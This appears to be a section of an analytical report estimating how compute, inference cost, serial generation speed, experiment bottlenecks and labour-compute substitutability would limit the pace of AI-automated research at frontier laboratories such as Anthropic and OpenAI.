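Anthropic has access to the capital that growth at this pace needs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) closely read the document the company filed before selling shares to the public and counted $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion of compute commitments. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a case study and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

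Chips may become a limit sooner. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI was using about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Leading laboratories have therefore been able to increase their compute faster than the world's total by taking a larger share of it. Once they use most of the world's AI chips, their growth will depend on how many more the industry produces. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year.

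Anthropic also has a strong motive to spend the money on research. Mowshowitz reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement ("closing the loop") the core of the business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. A company with that plan may well accept some lost sales for the sake of research.

It is harder to say how much Anthropic already spends on running AI researchers. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives three sets of figures about the company's own development work, including one on compute that covers a week in July. About 6% of the compute for AI R&D went to safety research, as did about 12% of the compute for AI-driven R&D, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). The 12% figure is not the share of R&D compute that AI-driven research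 uses.

The two percentages limit the share of compute that AI-driven R&D can take. Safety research used 6% of all AI R&D compute and 12% of the compute for AI-driven R&D. The safety research within AI-driven R&D can't have used more compute than all safety research did, so AI-driven R&D used at most half of the R&D compute. If R&D takes two-thirds of Anthropic's compute, AI-driven R&D takes no more than about a third. The share used for the models' own thinking could be far smaller, particularly if the AI-driven category includes experiments that the models launch.

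### What a tenth of the budget buys

A laboratory can clearly afford to spend heavily on inference for more than a handful of tasks. If it set aside 10% of a $40 billion annual compute budget, it would have $4 billion, enough for 40,000 tasks at $100,000 each, or about 110 a day.

If every task takes 60 hours, as the HAWK attack did, the 40,000 tasks in this budget add up to 2.4 million hours of work. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is a workforce handling only about 274 tasks at a time on average.

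These figures may be too low because they are based on $100,000 being the cost of the chips. If Anthropic calculated that amount from the prices customers pay, the chips cost much less. At more than five dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute, the same $4 billion would buy over 200,000 such tasks, with about 1,500 running at a time.

A laboratory may not have 40,000 questions worth this much. In the earlier example, one run in a hundred finds a way to cut serving costs by 1%. If that success rate held for all 40,000 runs, the laboratory would make 400 such improvements, which together would cut the cost of each answer by 98%. The serving bill would fall from $12 billion to a little over $200 million, so the last 1% saving would be worth about $2 million. With a one-in-a-hundred chance of finding it, the final run would have an expected value of roughly $20,000, well below its price.

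The bill might not shrink like that, because people use more answers when each one is cheaper. Axios reports that total spending on compute is still rising even though unit costs are plummeting. But the success rate would probably fall with more use, since researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, and different runs would sometimes find the same one. The average value of 40,000 tasks could be far below that of the best hundred.

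### Counting AI researchers

The number of AI researchers that a laboratory can run at once depends on how much calculation its chips do and how much each researcher needs:

N = (F × u) ÷ (c × v)

Here N is the number of copies running at the same time, F is the peak speed of the chips in FLOP per second, and u is utilisation, the fraction of that peak the chips achieve in practice. The number of FLOP per token is c, and each copy produces v tokens per second.

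Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic had the equivalent of over a million Nvidia H100s, and OpenAI about 1.74 million, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, 8-bit floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. A tenth of a one-million-chip fleet, or 100,000 chips, therefore has a peak speed of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

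The other inputs are round-number assumptions. Chips generating text spend much of their time moving data in and out of memory, so suppose they achieve 10% of their peak speed. A model that uses 10¹² parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, it needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The 100,000 chips deliver 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so they can run 200,000 copies.

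Using the whole fleet, the laboratory could run two million copies. This agrees with Ord's citation of an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips used to train a frontier model could afterwards run "millions" of copies of it. The 200,000 copies would write over 860 billion tokens a day. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, which predates reasoning models, quotes a figure from Sam Altman of around 100 billion tokens a day for all OpenAI's models.

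Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 per hour for an H100 chip in 2024. At a round $2, with two copies running on each chip, an ordinary AI researcher costs $1 an hour. The table shows how the figures change when each researcher needs more thinking to do the same work.

| Thinking per unit of work | Researchers running at once | Chips per researcher | Cost per researcher-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
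| Normal | 200,000 | 0.5 | $1 |
| 10 times normal | 20,000 | 5 | $10 |
| 100 times normal | 2,000 | 50 | $100 |
| 1,000 times normal | 200 | 500 | $1,000 |
| 10,000 times normal | 20 | 5,000 | $10,000 |

A thousandfold increase is plausible. The HAWK attack, at nearly $1,700 an hour, would fall a little below that row of the table. At the exchange rates from Ruiloba Portilla's data, making up for a thousandfold cut in training compute might take 3,000 to 16,000 times as many tokens. If each token cost the same, a tenth of the fleet would then run 13 to 67 researchers.

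How much research 200 AI researchers would do depends on their speed. If each worked around the clock at a person's pace, together they would match nearly 900 people working 2,000 hours a year. A laboratory with 1,000 human researchers would nearly double its workforce. Amodei estimates that AI systems work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. If the AI researchers kept that speed despite the extra thinking, they would match roughly 9,000 to 90,000 people.

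To keep that speed, the laboratory would have to do the extra thinking in parallel, for example by making many attempts at once. If the thinking had to happen in one long chain, the laboratory would have 200,000 copies that each worked a thousand times more slowly. A copy that started at 100 times human speed would slow to a tenth of human speed. Ord points out that the total work done per day falls by the same factor in both cases, but each result would arrive much later with one long chain.

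All these numbers could easily be off by a factor of ten. A laboratory could run ten times as many copies of a model that used only 10¹¹ parameters per token. Long contexts would reduce the number of copies, because each copy needs memory for everything it has read and written. Counting FLOP also leaves out improvements in how well chips serve agents. Epoch AI estimates that global capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

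### Why the first capable systems may be few

Ord sees the falling number of copies as a reason to expect less sudden change. If a model reaches human level through training alone, it may cost much less to run than human labour. Its developer could then deploy it widely straight away and use the large profits to buy chips for more copies. If the model needs heavy inference to reach the same level, the developer can run far fewer copies, and each might even cost more than the people it could replace. Ord suggests that policymakers could then see such systems demonstrated, and researchers could use them for safety work, before the systems transformed society.

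For AI research, this weakens the case that heavy inference would cause an explosion. If each AI researcher needs a thousand times as much inference, a budget that would have run 200,000 of them runs only 200. At $1,000 an hour, running each one around the clock costs almost $9 million a year. A laboratory would find that hard to justify except for results that its staff couldn't produce, or couldn't produce soon enough.

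However, the laboratory doesn't have to use this much compute on every task. Ord observes that a developer can adjust inference to the task, using perhaps a thousand times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on a simple one, whereas a bigger model needs more compute for every task. Suppose only 1% of a researcher's work needs a thousand times the normal inference compute. The average is then about 11 times normal, and a tenth of the fleet can run about 18,000 researchers instead of 200. The hard 1% would use about 90% of those chips.

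This helps only if the laboratory can tell in advance which questions need heavy thinking, and if those questions are a small part of the work. The second assumption is reasonable, because much of research is routine, such as fixing code or launching a run. But if the existing model can't do even routine research without very long thinking, the lower number is the right one.

### How long a thousandfold cost would last

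If prices keep falling as they have recently, the shortage of copies would be brief. Ruiloba Portilla measured the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. This cost depends on the price per token and the number of tokens a model needs. For each of several scores, Ruiloba Portilla tracked over time which model could reach it most cheaply. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a median factor of 73 a year.

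If the cost falls 73-fold each year, it will fall a thousandfold in log 1,000 ÷ log 73, or about 1.6, years. The chips that run the 200 AI researchers now could run about 1,700 after six months and 14,600 after a year. The laboratory could increase the number faster by also buying more chips.

The estimates vary widely. Weighting the results for different scores by their statistical precision gave a 32,000-fold annual fall, mostly because the very expensive o1 distorted the trend at one score threshold. Without that threshold, the weighted figure was 27-fold. Ruiloba Portilla also cites an Epoch AI estimate of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The last row below uses only Eth and Davidson's estimate that software efficiency doubles every six months.

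| Fall in cost per year | Time to fall a thousandfold | Researchers after one year, starting from 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 900 times | 1.0 years | 180,000 |
| 73 times | 1.6 years | 14,600 |
| 50 times | 1.8 years | 10,000 |
| 27 times | 2.1 years | 5,400 |
| 9 times | 3.1 years | 1,800 |
| 4 times | 5.0 years | 800 |

Even the slower rates make a thousandfold cost temporary, but there are reasons to doubt that the faster ones apply to AI research. They are based on benchmark scores, and developers may find it easier to improve a small model's results on familiar kinds of test than its ability to do research. They are also based on the prices companies charge, which can fall because of competition as well as cheaper computing. And they describe falling prices for abilities that models already had, some of them quite modest by today's standards.

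Falling prices also affect whether expensive inference is worth buying. If a result costs $100,000 today and will cost about $1,400 in a year, a laboratory that buys it now is mostly paying to have it a year early. That may be worthwhile in a race with rivals, or if other research depends on the result. Otherwise, the laboratory might do better to wait and run 73 such tasks for the same money.

### Whether prices would fall as fast under a cap

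Prices have fallen recently while training compute was growing about fivefold a year. Ruiloba Portilla attributes the falls to more efficient hardware, smaller models and other algorithmic progress. A cap on training compute would not restrict hardware development, but it could slow the other two.

Developers have made models cheaper to run by overtraining them, which means making them smaller than the size that makes the best use of their training compute and training them on more data. According to Ruiloba Portilla, models have shrunk by roughly half every 15 months relative to that size. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that overtraining could save at most 0.7 orders of magnitude of inference compute in exchange for 1.2 orders of magnitude more training compute.

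A laboratory already training at the cap can't use overtraining to make its best model cheaper to run without losing some capability. Making a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP five times cheaper to run in this way would take a training run of about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, sixteen times the cap. The laboratory could still make less capable models cheaper, because better methods would let it reach an older level of capability with part of its compute allowance and use the rest for overtraining. Prices could therefore keep falling quickly for older capabilities but more slowly for the best ones.

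A laboratory that cannot trade more training compute for less inference can need much more compute in total. Epoch AI gives the example of a laboratory that uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ operations) for training and 100 for inference. If ten times more training compute lets it use ten times less inference for the same performance, it can switch to 10 of each and cut the total from 101 to 20. More generally, suppose β orders of magnitude more training compute replace α orders of magnitude of inference. If T is training compute and I is inference compute, shifting by an amount t toward inference changes the total to 10^(−βt) × T + 10^(αt) × I. The total is lowest when αI = βT, which means using a fraction α ÷ (α + β) of the compute for training. With Ruiloba Portilla's figure of 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for each order of magnitude of training, that fraction would be 58%. A capped laboratory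 with a great deal of inference to run would have a training share well below that, and would need more total compute for the same performance.

The same exchange rate gives a rough estimate of how much a cap would slow the fall in prices. Training compute has grown by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. At 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference per order of magnitude of training compute, this growth alone could cut the inference needed for a given result about 9.5-fold a year. Dividing the 73-fold annual fall in prices by 9.5 leaves a 7.7-fold annual fall under a fixed size cap, so prices would take 3.4 years to fall a thousandfold instead of 1.6. Under a growth cap of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, prices would fall about 15-fold a year, and a thousandfold fall would take 2.6 years.

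That calculation probably overstates the direct effect of training growth, because the cheapest model at a given score is rarely the one with the most training compute, and bigger models usually cost more per token. But it also assumes that algorithms would improve just as quickly under a cap. They may not if developers discover some improvements by scaling up or rely on ever larger models to teach small ones.

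The AI researchers could also work on reducing their own cost by writing faster inference code. Heavy spending on inference works well for code like this, which a computer can check quickly. A tenfold improvement would let the same chips run 2,000 researchers instead of 200, without a training run.

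## How far serial speed limits research done by long thinking

Running more AI researchers in parallel gets more research done each day, but it doesn't make any of them finish a long chain of reasoning sooner. This matters even for a laboratory with plenty of chips, because an intelligence explosion requires each round of improvements to arrive faster than the last.

### Why a model writes one token at a time

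A model can read a long prompt quickly because all the text is there from the start, so the chips can process many tokens at once. Writing is slower because each new token depends on the one before it. The model has to finish one pass through its parameters before it can start the next.

For the simplest case, in which a single chip runs the whole model, Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per token as the larger of two quantities:

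time per token = max(pN ÷ B, 2Nb ÷ C)

The first quantity is the time the chip takes to read the model's N parameters from memory, at p bytes per parameter and a memory bandwidth of B bytes per second. The second is the time it takes to do the arithmetic, where b is the batch size (the number of requests the chip serves together) and C is the chip's speed in FLOP per second.

An H100 can read up to 3.3 trillion bytes a second, so reading all the parameters of a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters takes at least 21 milliseconds. The chip must do this for each token, which limits it to 47 tokens a second for a single request. The arithmetic for each token takes only 0.07 milliseconds, so the chip spends nearly all its time reading memory. It could serve about 300 requests at once, each at the same speed, because they all use the same parameters. Each token would then cost a three-hundredth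 as much.

A laboratory can speed up a model by splitting it across several chips, so that each reads only part of it. But the model computes its layers one after another, and the chips have to exchange results within each layer before they can continue. Erdil counts four of these exchanges in a standard layer, and even a small one can take tens of microseconds. With 100 layers and 20 microseconds per exchange, communication alone takes 8 milliseconds per token, which limits the model to 125 tokens a second however fast the chips calculate. Adding chips eventually slows the model down, because larger groups take longer to exchange results.

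Speculative decoding partly gets around the rule that a model generates one token at a time. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and discards everything after the first mistake. If the large model accepts each token with 80% probability, a draft of four gives about three tokens per pass. Erdil finds that this can roughly halve the time per token. Even so, GPT-4's estimated maximum speed on H100s is 106 tokens a second. Reaching it would take 460 chips, and the estimate relies on an unofficial description of the model's design.

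Long contexts also slow generation, because the chips reread stored data about the earlier text for every new token. Each request has its own stored data, while the whole batch shares the parameters. Mistral Large 2, an open-weight model, has 244 gigabytes of parameters, and each request with 100,000 tokens of context adds 36 gigabytes. With seven or more such requests, the chips spend longer reading this data than reading the parameters. DeepSeek-V3 needs only about a sixth as much data per token of context, so better designs reduce this delay considerably.

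Smaller models are faster, but less than proportionally. Erdil's rule of thumb is that speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters. Replacing training with longer thinking therefore increases the time per answer more than it increases inference compute. On GPQA-Diamond, it took 14 times as many tokens to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. That meant about four and a half times as much inference compute, but the answers would take about eight times as long.

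### What faster serving costs

A laboratory can speed up each request by serving fewer of them together, which leaves less data to read and exchange. But fewer requests then share the cost of the chips. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports tests of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system in which each request received 31.9 tokens a second when 1,536 ran at once, and 160.9 when only five did. Total output fell from about 49,000 tokens a second to 800. If both tests used the same number of chips, the fivefold increase in speed took 61 times as much chip time per token.

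The trade-off between speed and cost is milder at other points. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks chips, measured the open-weight model GLM 5.3 on Nvidia's GB300 chips in replayed coding sessions. Increasing the speed from 152 to 213 tokens a second raised the cost from 4.1 to 6.3 cents per million tokens, and increasing it further to 274 raised the cost to 17.6 cents.

Customers can also buy speed directly. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, fast mode is up to 2.5 times as fast and costs $80 per million output tokens instead of $40. Anthropic's *Fast mode* says the feature runs the same model in a faster configuration, with no loss of capability. Willison (2026) noted that in February the same speed increase on Claude Opus 4.6 cost six times the normal price.

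| Comparison | Increase in speed | Increase in cost per token |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3, 152 to 213 tokens a second | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| GLM 5.3, 152 to 274 tokens a second | 1.8 times | 4.3 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | up to 2.5 times | 2 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode in February | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| Vera Rubin, 1,536 requests to 5 | 5 times | about 61 times |

The Claude figures are prices, so they may partly reflect what customers will pay. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a speed of 52.8 tokens a second for Claude Opus 5, which implies about 130 in fast mode.

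New hardware has increased the number of copies that can run at once more than it has increased the speed of each copy. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP. Nexithon Technologies reports that, on this index, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for agentic work across all requests, with only 2.5 times the 8-bit computing speed. By contrast, Erdil calculated that the highest speed for a single request rose by only 45% across the three Nvidia generations up to the H100, from 105 to 152 tokens a second for a 70-billion-parameter model.

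Still, newer chips can run models at high speed with much less power. At 160 tokens a second per user, NVIDIA measured up to 30 times as much output per megawatt from Vera Rubin as from GB300. A laboratory with the newest chips could therefore run far more automated researchers at that speed with the same power.

### A project of 1,000 dependent steps

Suppose a research project has 1,000 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. If the model writes 20,000 tokens per step at 100 tokens a second, the project takes about 56 hours. If each step needs a hundred times as many tokens, all written in sequence, the project takes 231 days. At 1,000 tokens a second it would take 23 days, but that speed is more than seven times that of Opus 5's fast mode.

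The delay depends on how the laboratory arranges the extra thinking:

| Thinking per step | At 100 tokens a second | At 1,000 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 56 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 100 times as much, in one chain | 231 days | 23 days |
| 100 times as much, as ten parallel chains, each ten times as long | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 100 times as much, as 100 parallel attempts of normal length | 56 hours | 5.6 hours |
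| 100 times as much in one chain, but on only 10 of the 1,000 steps | 111 hours | 11 hours |

These times leave out experiments and the work of choosing between attempts.

Whether 231 days is slow depends on how long people would take. If each step took a person an hour, the project would take 25 weeks of full-time work, or 175 days. With normal thinking, the model would be about 75 times as fast. With a hundred times as much thinking in one chain, it would be slower than the person, and the laboratory would have reason to use it only if its staff couldn't do the work.

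### What parallel work can replace

Independent attempts, such as trying a thousand ways to speed up a piece of code, are the easiest work to do in parallel because none depends on another's result. The same is true of searching the literature or looking for errors in a proof.

Parallel work can sometimes replace a chain of steps too, though it takes more work in total. Suppose one of 1,000 changes to a training program made it slower. An engineer can find that change in about ten successive tests, each halving the number of candidates. With enough chips, the engineer could instead test all 1,000 versions at once and have the answer after one round. A two-round search would take 62 tests, with 31 in the first round to cut the list to about 32 changes and 31 in the second to find the right one.

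This works because the engineer knows from the start which tests might be useful, which nobody knows in much research. A surprising result may suggest an experiment that no one would have thought of beforehand, and a mathematician often can't state the second half of an argument until the first half works. If each of five steps had ten possible results, a laboratory would have to prepare for 100,000 sequences to cover them all.

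The attack on HAWK, which cost about $100,000 in usage over 60 hours, probably relied heavily on parallel work. A single chain running at 100 tokens a second would produce about 22 million tokens in that time, which would cost under $2,000 even at Fable 5.2's fast-mode price. Claude Mythos Preview may have cost more per token, and rereading earlier text adds to the bill, but the simplest explanation for the difference in cost is that many copies worked at once.

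Splitting the work can also make the results worse, as it did for some of the newest models on FrontierMath in the AISI tests. If those models are typical, the table's rows for shorter chains are too optimistic for hard reasoning.

### Duplicated effort

Even when researchers can work in parallel, a hundred of them rarely make a hundred times as much progress as one. Some have the same idea, and others spend weeks on work that a colleague's result will soon make irrelevant. Economists usually represent this by modeling useful effort as L^λ, where L is the number of researchers and λ is between zero and one. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers do ten times as much useful work. If it is 0.75, they do about 32 times as much.

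Nobody knows the right exponent for AI researchers. Copies of one model might duplicate each other's work more than people do, because they tend to have the same ideas. But they could also share notes instantly and follow a common plan, which human laboratories struggle to do.

Making each researcher faster avoids this problem because it doesn't increase the number working at once, so fast serving can be worth its higher price. Suppose a laboratory can afford 1,000 copies of Fable 5.2 at normal speed. In fast mode, each copy writes 2.5 times as many tokens an hour at twice the price per token, so it costs five times as much to run and the laboratory can afford only 200. With an exponent of 0.5, the 1,000 normal copies do the work of about 32 researchers who never duplicate anything, and the 200 fast copies do the work of 35. With an exponent of 0.75, the normal copies do the work of 178 such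 researchers and the fast copies do the work of 133. At February's price, which was six times the normal rate, the fast copies would do less work than the normal ones in both cases.

AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, assumes that a huge increase in research labour would speed up progress much less than proportionally. A fifth of a laboratory's compute would run 200,000 copies of an AI at 40 times human speed, equivalent to about 8 million workers, but progress would be only about 25 times as fast. This summary of the figures comes from a reader's comment on *State of play of AI progress*, a sceptical response by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in Interconnects.

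Duplicated effort can't account for all of that reduction. If a laboratory replaced each of its researchers with one equally good copy running 40 times as fast, and thinking were all that mattered, progress would be 40 times as fast even without additional copies. The scenario's figure is only 25, so something other than thinking must limit progress.

### Waiting for experiments

Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl originally applied to parallel computers, describes what happens when only part of a job gets faster. If a fraction p of the time goes on work that becomes s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

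1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose a project lasts 100 days, with 90 days of thinking and coding and 10 days of waiting for experiments. If AI does the thinking and coding 100 times as fast, those 90 days shrink to 0.9 and the project takes 10.9 days, which is about nine times as fast. Even if the thinking and coding took no time, the 10 days of waiting would remain, so the project could be at most ten times as fast.

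| Share of the time that speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

AI 2027's speed-up looks demanding in these terms. AI researchers that think 40 times as fast as people can make progress 25 times as fast only if waiting makes up no more than about 1.5% of the original time. Lambert thinks speed-ups approaching a hundredfold are very unlikely because they must include the time for training models. He also doubts that AI could take over the messier parts of research, such as exploring data and following hunches.

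The commenter replies that AI 2027 attributes only a fivefold speed-up to systems that fully automate research engineering, and the larger figures to AI that beats people at all of AI research. The commenter expects about a threefold speed-up from systems that automate research engineering. If threefold were the limit, Amdahl's law would imply that people spend about two-thirds of research time on tasks those systems can take over.

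The law treats the waiting time as fixed, which is too pessimistic. Better researchers might need fewer experiments, or get the same information from shorter ones. They could also plan several follow-ups in advance and run them at the same time, if the laboratory has enough experiment compute. Working on other projects while an experiment runs keeps the chips busy but doesn't shorten the wait, so a project with 20 successive two-day experiments still takes at least 40 days.

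### Waiting for training runs

A better training method can't make the AI researchers more capable until the laboratory has trained a model with it. In the Forethought report, Eth and Davidson treat this as one of two major obstacles to a software intelligence explosion, since training each new generation could take months. They argue that algorithmic progress also shortens training runs and experiments, so the obstacle could shrink as progress speeds up. If efficiency doubles every six months, as they estimate, a run that takes four months now would take two months half a year later.

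But that shorter run produces a model of the same capability, and a laboratory in a feedback loop wants a better one. If its methods become 16 times as efficient, it could match the old model in about a week, or train for another four months to get a model that would previously have needed 16 times the compute. A one-month run would be a compromise, equivalent to four times the old compute. The reply works, but the laboratory can't put the whole gain into both speed and capability.

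A cap on the size of training runs reduces this obstacle. Colossus 2 could finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days, and a site with twice as many chips might need only five. Without a cap, laboratories have tended to use additional chips for bigger runs, so the runs have stayed long. If the cap rose by a factor of 1.6 a year, runs would still get shorter if the laboratory's computing power grew faster.

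Training has serial steps too, because each update to the parameters starts from the result of the last. This is a particular problem in reinforcement learning for models that think at length. If each attempt is a million tokens long and the model generates 100 tokens a second, every round takes almost three hours. A thousand successive rounds would take 116 days, however many attempts the laboratory ran in parallel. The laboratory could start new attempts before the slowest ones finished, but those attempts would come from a slightly outdated version of the model.

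### The start of automation and the pace afterwards

Serial speed is unlikely to stop a laboratory from starting to automate its research. The laboratory can begin with problems that suit parallel attempts and use very long chains of thought only for the few steps that need them. Serial speed might prevent a start only if nearly every step needed so much unbroken thinking that people could finish first, as in the 231-day project.

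The pace of research afterwards is more vulnerable to slow serial thinking. Suppose that each research cycle doubles the efficiency of the laboratory's methods and takes 53 days, made up of 23 days of thinking, 20 days of experiments and a ten-day training run. Efficiency then doubles about seven times a year and rises roughly 120-fold. That is far more than the fourfold annual gain that Eth and Davidson estimated with human researchers, but the rate of improvement doesn't increase unless the cycle gets shorter. If the thinking takes 231 days, the cycle takes 261 days and efficiency rises only about 2.6-fold a year, which is slower than their estimate for human researchers.

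A real laboratory would overlap its projects and adopt improvements as they arrived, so it could beat both figures. It could also shorten the thinking if new models reached the same conclusions in fewer tokens. But for progress to keep accelerating, the experiments and training runs would have to get shorter too, because they would make each cycle last 30 days even if thinking took no time.

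## Whether experiments become the bottleneck

Running more AI researchers gives a laboratory more ideas, but it usually has to test them, which takes chips. A laboratory with plenty of inference compute can keep speeding up if careful thinking can replace some of the tests. If every idea needs its own test, the supply of compute for experiments determines how fast research goes, however many AI researchers the laboratory runs.

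### Two inputs to research

Economists model a laboratory's output of useful research as a production function, F(K, L), where K is experiment compute and L is research labour. Heavy inference increases L but not K, and it may even reduce K, because AI researchers and experiments run on the same chips.

Suppose a laboratory can answer any question either by running one experiment or by having a researcher spend ten hours analysing old results. The number of questions it answers is then F = K + L ÷ 10, where K is the number of experiments and L is the hours of analysis. The laboratory could stop running experiments altogether and replace each one with ten more hours of analysis.

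Suppose instead that every idea takes ten hours to develop and one experiment to test, so F is the smaller of K and L ÷ 10. If the laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, it can use only 1,000 hours of thinking a month. A million hours would still produce only 100 tested ideas.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures where real research falls between these extremes. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising laboratory raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. σ is infinite if the inputs can replace each other perfectly, because the laboratory switches entirely to the cheaper one, and zero if it needs them in fixed proportion. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

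### The ceiling on progress

A standard formula covers the whole range:

F(K, L) = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The halves give the two inputs equal weight. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. That leaves only the compute term, so F can't rise above K × 2^(−1/ρ). If ρ is −0.2, for example, the ceiling is 2⁵, or 32 times the starting pace.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this formula to calculate the maximum speed of progress with a fixed amount of compute. The last column below gives those limits, and the other columns apply the formula to smaller increases in labour.

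| σ | ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | about 6 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |

Sceptics at Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would speed up progress only about sixfold.

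Forethought doubts that such estimates apply to an intelligence explosion. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also describe the effect of adding workers, but automated researchers might become smarter and faster too. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Forethought thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and puts the chance of a large software explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%.

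It also argues that values in that range make little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests they matter sooner, because with a thousand times the labour, the pace is already three times as high when ρ is 0 as when it is −0.2.

A laboratory that depends on very expensive inference may be far from reaching the ceiling, though. The 200 AI researchers in the earlier example, working at human speed, didn't quite double the laboratory's workforce. Doubling the labour raises the pace of research by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 41% if it is 1. The value of σ becomes important once cheaper inference lets the laboratory run far more AI researchers, although a σ very close to zero would make extra labour useless from the start.

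Moving chips from experiments to inference also lowers the ceiling, which is proportional to K. A laboratory that gave half of its experiment compute to AI researchers would halve the fastest pace it could reach.

### Two estimates from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They collected yearly data on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data start in 2014 for DeepMind and 2016 for OpenAI, but cover only 2022 to 2024 for Anthropic and the last two of those years for DeepSeek. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

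Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so the companies had a reason to use more compute per employee. How strongly they responded indicates how easily compute and labour replace each other. In the first model, the relationship is

ln(K ÷ H) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + a constant

where H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The slope of the line is σ. Whitfill and Wu let the constant differ between companies, and estimated σ at 2.58. Compute per employee had risen by more than enough to offset its falling price, which is how a company behaves when the two are good substitutes.

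The second model assumes that small tests are too unreliable, so researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. As the runs grow, useful tests have to grow with them. Whitfill and Wu replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could afford:

E = x × K ÷ T

T is the laboratory's training compute, and x reflects how well the laboratory can extrapolate from smaller runs. If it can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000.

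On this measure, the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, because training runs grew quickly enough to outweigh the fall in the price of each unit of compute. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they couldn't replace experiments with labour. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that a laboratory needs labour and experiments in fixed proportion.

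The two results have opposite implications for an intelligence explosion. If σ is above 1, AI labour can keep accelerating progress with a fixed stock of chips, provided new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires each discovery to make later ones so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could already have set one off, a condition Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

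### How far to trust the estimates

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with parts of the data and with a different way of calculating compute prices:

| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

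They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 in the last row is below 1, the threshold under which the inputs are complements. It is only about one standard error below, so it doesn't show that they are complements, but it does show that the more optimistic estimate depends on how one prices a chip. At 0.89 the formula does have a ceiling, but it is more than 300 times the starting pace.

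The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had one press report, which put OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 at a third of its spending on training compute. They applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor throughout, their estimate of σ wouldn't change, but it would if the error varied over time.

This problem is especially serious for the second model. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments, which is the model's key input, never varies in the data. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which probably helps explain why the model accounts for 98% of the variation in compute per employee. The close fit is therefore weak evidence for the model.

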